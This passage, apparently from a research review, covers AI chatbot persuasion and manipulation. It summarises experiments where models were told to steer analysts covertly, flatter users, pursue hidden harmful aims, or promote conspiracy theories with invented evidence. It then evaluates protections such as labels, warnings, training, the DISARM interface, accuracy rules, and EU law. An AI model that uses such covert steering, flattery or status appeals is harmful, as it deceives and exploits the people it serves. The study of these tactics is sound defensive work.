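Sabour's participants were about 31 years old on average, and few were past retirement age. Age had no clear link to their decisions, but with so few older people, the study could have missed a large difference between 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds.

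Statistics on fraud victims aren't a reliable measure of which groups are more susceptible, because they also reflect exposure and wealth. If retired people receive twice as many scam messages as students and are equally likely to fall for each one, about twice as many of them will become victims. If they also have ten times the savings, their total losses may be twenty times as large. They would then need more protection than students, even though they were no easier to fool. Romance-baiting groups skew the statistics further by dropping anyone who turns out to be poor.

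Evidence on loneliness is also indirect. Training manuals for scam workers describe lonely people as good targets, but that doesn't show that promises work better on lonely people than on others. Sabour and colleagues found no clear link between social support, which is related to loneliness, and either kind of decision. However, their chatbots gave advice about fitness trackers and criticism at work, and didn't offer love or company, which a lonely person might be most willing to pay for.

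### Professional analysts

Expertise seems to protect people less than one might hope. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin with 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without AI.

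The analysts had to judge whether an advice programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative was working and whether the cooperative should expand it. They made four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. The others were how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data.

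For each decision, the researchers tossed a coin to choose which option the AI would favour, and they didn't tell the analysts. They told the AI to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the AI's option 86 percent of the time. Without any influence, they would have chosen it about 50 percent of the time, because a coin toss decided which option the AI favoured. If analysts pick an option 86 percent of the time when the AI favours it and 14 percent when the AI favours the other one, the coin toss shifts their choice by 72 points. Agreement was similar across the four decisions. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives 92 percent for the measure of productivity, 90 percent for the weighting, 82 percent for the comparison and 81 percent for the choice of farms.

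Some analysts stated a preference before the AI made its case. They changed their minds 60 percent of the time when the AI favoured the other option and 6 percent of the time when it agreed with them. People sometimes change their minds for their own reasons, so the 6 percent should be subtracted, which leaves an effect of 54 points, lower than 72. Committing to a view first may give some protection, or people may speak up early mainly on questions where they feel sure.

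When analysts explained their decisions afterwards, 77 percent reused the AI's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent said where the arguments had come from. Just over half of those who answered the final questionnaire felt that the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the AI's. Yet the AI had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the larger role, Obozrevatel reports.

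This last result does compare susceptibility between groups. The coin toss determined the AI's preference in both groups, so if one group had followed that preference more often, this would have reflected a stronger effect on that group. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, feeling independent appears to be poor evidence that an expert was independent.

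The AI had less influence on the analysts' final advice. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured something else. The researchers attribute the weaker influence to the analysts having by then calculated results and a threshold for how well the programme had to work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, a broader measure of the effect on the final advice had a p-value of 0.037 in a simple comparison and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics. Both tests looked for an effect in only one direction. Allowing for either direction would roughly double the p-values, so the effect on the final advice remains uncertain.

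The experiment can't show whether experts are harder or easier to influence than other people, because no amateurs took part. Amateurs might have followed the AI almost every time, or might have been too confused by its arguments to follow them at all. The 11 analysts who worked without AI can't serve as a comparison, because nobody tried to influence them and they had less experience on average. Six of those 11 made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used AI, but the analysts chose whether to use it, so the AI may not explain the difference.

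A large experiment with members of the public gives an idea of how far people in general follow an AI, though it doesn't allow a direct comparison. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions and let them answer that they didn't know. Some saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. TecnoAndroid reports that their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

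Those people followed the AI into mistakes, whereas the analysts picked one of two reasonable methods. Someone with no strong view does nothing wrong by accepting a sound argument for either one. The danger comes when many people get the same advice. Suppose ten teams use the same model to evaluate the same policy, and the model recommends whichever measure makes such policies look good. The ten reports would then agree, and a government might mistake them for ten independent findings.

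Herdağdelen and colleagues strengthened the AI's preferences to measure their effect, so an ordinary assistant would probably influence analysts less. Each analyst also did only one task, in one field and with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The AI influenced analysts by arguing about method. It offered them no reward and made no appeal to their standing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an expert would resist the promise of a bonus or a remark about what the best analysts do.

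### Groups and methods still missing from the research

These experiments often omit the people researchers worry about most. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who was under 18, had a current mental or physical illness, or had no previous experience with AI assistants. Akbulut and colleagues recruited people who do tasks online for pay, which leaves out those who rarely use a computer.

There are good ethical reasons to exclude vulnerable people from experiments on manipulation. A chatbot that encourages a depressed person to blame themselves could do harm, even if the researchers explain the experiment an hour later. But excluding vulnerable people means that the average effects may understate the effect on those at greatest risk. It is equally possible that some of them are more wary than average because of past bad experiences. Researchers could study them using harmless requests,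 such as a chatbot recommending one of two equally good free apps, though people may respond differently when they have something to lose.

None of these experiments compared how different groups respond specifically to promised benefits or appeals to status. They also didn't report whether people who are unusually materialistic, or who care a great deal about status, are easier for an AI to influence.

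Theory doesn't predict the results very well. A payout of £300 matters more to someone who is behind on the rent than to someone with £50,000 in the bank, so poverty might make a false promise more tempting. But the £100 deposit required to get the payout also matters more to the poorer person, who may be more careful with it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the person can raise the deposit and how desperate they are.

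In their review, Anderson and colleagues found a desire for respect across cultures, ages and personalities. This suggests that appeals to status could work on many kinds of people, but it doesn't show who is most susceptible. Someone who cares greatly about rank might respond strongly to a warning about rivals, or might have heard so many that another makes no difference.

The proposed experiment with freelancers and an £8 AI tool could test this if the researchers also asked each freelancer, before the conversation, how much they care about doing better than others. Suppose 20 percent of freelancers buy the tool when rivals aren't mentioned. Mentioning rivals raises this to 30 percent among those who care little about rank and to 40 percent among those who care a lot. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the second effect is larger than the first, the researchers would need about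 600 people in each of the four groups, or 2,400 in all. That is ten times as many as Sabour and colleagues had, but far fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited.

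## Trials of warnings, corrections and other protections

Researchers can't yet say reliably who is most susceptible to AI manipulation, so they have mostly tested protections meant for everyone. Some warn or train people, some comment on a conversation as it happens, and others change the model. The trials covered politics, personal disputes, shopping and other subjects. In one trial, a chatbot tried to get money out of people by any means it could. None of the trials tested a protection against appeals to rivalry or status.

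### Labels that identify the AI

The simplest protection is to tell people that a machine wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed the increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, and an effect of more than 2 points in either direction is unlikely.

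Some earlier studies did find that AI labels have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But an argument can change people's minds even if they judge it unpersuasive.

Labels don't seem to help in live conversations either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. They chose 60 policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one.

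The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98 percent of each group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. A label might matter more to the targets of romance baiting, who rarely suspect that they are talking to a machine, but scammers would be unlikely to obey a labelling rule.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

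### Warnings about what the AI is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions to promote a particular policy, argue for it in certain ways, and hide its purpose. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the other groups. People in this group also argued back more and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The trial doesn't show which part of the disclosure caused these differences. In practice, the company running the chatbot would have to write the disclosure, and could lie in it.

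A general warning may help protect people even if they don't know what a chatbot has been instructed to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. Across two experiments, warnings cut the shift in opinion by about 48 percent, or about 2 points on average, though how far the chatbots moved people varied a great deal by topic. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference, perhaps because they could see that once it started arguing. The warnings didn't clearly reduce people's trust in AI generally, but the experiments didn't test whether the warnings would also make people resist good advice.

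Warnings have worked less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw one that added that this could harm their relationships. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but neither clearly reduced their belief that they had been right or made them more willing to repair the relationship.

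The banners may still have had a small benefit. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

The difference between the two trials may come from what people had to do to heed the warning. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots nearly always argued against the participant's opinion, so anyone who took the warning seriously could keep that opinion. The flattering chatbot told people they had behaved well, so they had to think worse of themselves to discount what it said.

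Disclosing a conflict of interest is also a kind of warning, and it can fail for other reasons. Investors who knew that their bank would earn a bonus from their choice still followed its chatbot's advice, possibly because they didn't know which fund paid the bonus. But in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels that showed shoppers exactly which books were sponsored also made no clear difference.

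People can know which way an adviser is biased without knowing how much to correct for it. Suppose an adviser who earns a commission says that a fund will probably grow by 8 percent a year. An honest estimate might be 7 percent or 3 percent, and a customer with no other source can't tell how much to subtract. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's views on housing can fall back on their own, but someone choosing from 5,500 unfamiliar books has no earlier choice to return to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also cites research in which disclosure backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. That pressure may be weaker with a machine, since refusing a human adviser can feel like an accusation.

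### Training people in advance

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated good answers and picked the replies that would earn the highest reward. Some examples showed how models appeal to emotions or tailor a message to the reader. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Participants then used a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, demanded money for no particular reason or recommended hotels.

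Among the 274 participants, the training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. In the control group, 32 percent of people agreed to pay when the chatbot asked them for money without a cause. If the training worked equally well for such requests, that share would fall to about 22 percent. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could range from almost nothing to a cut of more than half.

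The demand for money came closest, in any of these trials, to testing a false promise. One participant agreed to pay, despite the training, because the chatbot had said a refund was available. All the payments were imaginary, though, and people might be more careful with their own money. Trained participants were also less likely to give to charity, so the training may have made them resist persuasion in general. The researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted.

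Another approach, inoculation, shows people weak examples of a manipulative tactic so that they can resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating to about 5.4 million YouTube users. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from misleading content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, however, inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation but helped them tell truth from falsehood only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

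Most of that research used posts and articles, which can't reply to the reader. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested advance exposure with a chatbot. Briefing people on the chatbot's tactics beforehand didn't clearly reduce how often they followed its manipulative recommendations, but with only about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

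The same trial also tested warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that mixed ordinary help with flattery, favouritism towards a brand and other tricks. For some participants, an animated dog in the browser gave a warning when a separate model detected one of these tricks. People followed 72 percent of the manipulative recommendations without protection and 54 percent with the dog's warnings. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63 percent, which wasn't clearly better than no protection.

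The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them better at spotting manipulation themselves. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged one correctly. Overall, participants flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages and followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with flattery, more than for any other tactic. This is one of the few signs that status appeals may be especially hard to notice, although the recommendations may also have differed between tactics.

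The largest effect came from DISARM, an interface that researchers presented in October 2026. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Half used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which also named the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social).

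From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might be affecting the user and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counted the tactics used so far. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried it mostly found it overwhelming and ignored it.

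Participants moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 percent. Those with DISARM also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and well-intentioned, though their intention to follow its advice fell by less. Few confronted it. They questioned its motives in about 5 percent of their messages and disputed what it said in 28 percent.

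The researchers gave DISARM an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use. Before each reply, the chatbot recorded the tactic it was about to use and the hidden aim behind it, and the interface displayed that record. A real company with a hidden objective would not supply that record. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Scam filters have likewise failed to recognise the friendly early stages of romance baiting.

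It is also unclear which part of DISARM protected people, because it revealed the chatbot's aim as well as its tactics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial suggests that revealing the aim alone might account for much of the effect. The results don't show whether the tags worked equally well against each of the 17 tactics, which included flattery and false scarcity. No one used DISARM with an honest chatbot, and people might reject good advice if a detector wrongly tagged it.

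### Restricting and correcting the model

Protections built into a model don't depend on people paying attention. In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory using only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares this experiment with their second, in which the same model was free to lie.

| | Free to lie | Told to be accurate |
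|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when arguing for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when arguing against it | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracies by roughly two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. The two columns come from separately recruited groups, which may differ in other ways. But within the third experiment, where the model was randomly assigned to promote or debunk conspiracies, debunking was clearly more effective.

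Part of the drop came from the conversations, about 15 percent of those where the model was supposed to promote the theory, in which it didn't really try, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points across these conversations. Even when the model did as instructed, it had only 64 percent of its earlier effect.

A company can also build such a restriction into its model. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it promoted the theory in 21 percent of conversations, argued against it in 63 percent and refused in 16 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted it in 88 to 97 percent. A restriction in one model therefore protects that model's users but doesn't stop a propagandist from using another.

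Corrections also worked well. At the end of the first experiment, people learned that the model had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately, everyone received it and the researchers knew what the model had said. Someone who has sent money to a swindler may not learn the truth until weeks later, when changing their mind won't get the money back.

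### Would accuracy rules stop promises and status appeals?

A rule that a chatbot may make only accurate claims should stop it from promising to double someone's money within a year, because it has no basis for that promise. The rule would do less to prevent vaguer promises that nobody can check, such as "this could change your life".

Status appeals are even harder to guard against because they can be true. A chatbot may say nothing inaccurate when it compares a designer only with ten better-paid ones, chosen to make her feel like a failure. Among Costello and colleagues' conversations arguing for a conspiracy theory under the accuracy rule, the most accurate quarter still raised belief by about 5 points.

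An accuracy rule may also have worked unusually well in that experiment because most of the theories were false, so the model had little accurate material to use. Someone who wants to make a user feel left behind has plenty of accurate material, because almost everyone is behind someone else.

A stricter rule could forbid a chatbot from leaving a false overall impression. The chatbot would then have to show the designer a fair sample of her peers. That would help with skewed comparisons, but not with fair ones that are irrelevant to her decision. To cover those, the rule would also have to require relevance, which is much harder to check than accuracy.

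Giving the chatbot nothing to sell would avoid the problem. To reduce flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models offer several perspectives or, before taking a user's side in a dispute, ask questions that help the user think it through. They haven't yet tested either approach.

### Laws and company policies

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation. One clause covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. Another covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their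 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot that took someone's savings by falsely promising to double them would probably fall under the first clause. One that misled a million investors and cost each of them 6 pence would be a harder case, even though harm to a group can count. The second clause doesn't require a lie, so it might cover a truthful offer of an expensive loan that a system times for the week when someone can't pay the rent. It doesn't mention loneliness or low self-esteem, so a chatbot that exploited either would usually be covered only if it fell under the first clause.

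Most truthful appeals to status probably fall outside both. A remark that competitors have already bought a tool looks much like ordinary advertising, and the Act's preamble says that common, lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with the most powerful models. Companies that sign it agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation. The code covers models that could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and isn't aimed at a chatbot that flatters one customer into a bad purchase.

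AI companies' own safety frameworks also focus on severe harm. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, and most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). The threshold is meant to identify models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro using experiments like those by Akbulut and colleagues.

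OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion in April 2025 from the four dangerous capabilities its framework had tracked since 2023. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Rules for everyday behaviour can in principle cover small cases, such as routine flattery, that fall below a threshold for severe harm. But they don't commit the company to holding back a model for being too persuasive.
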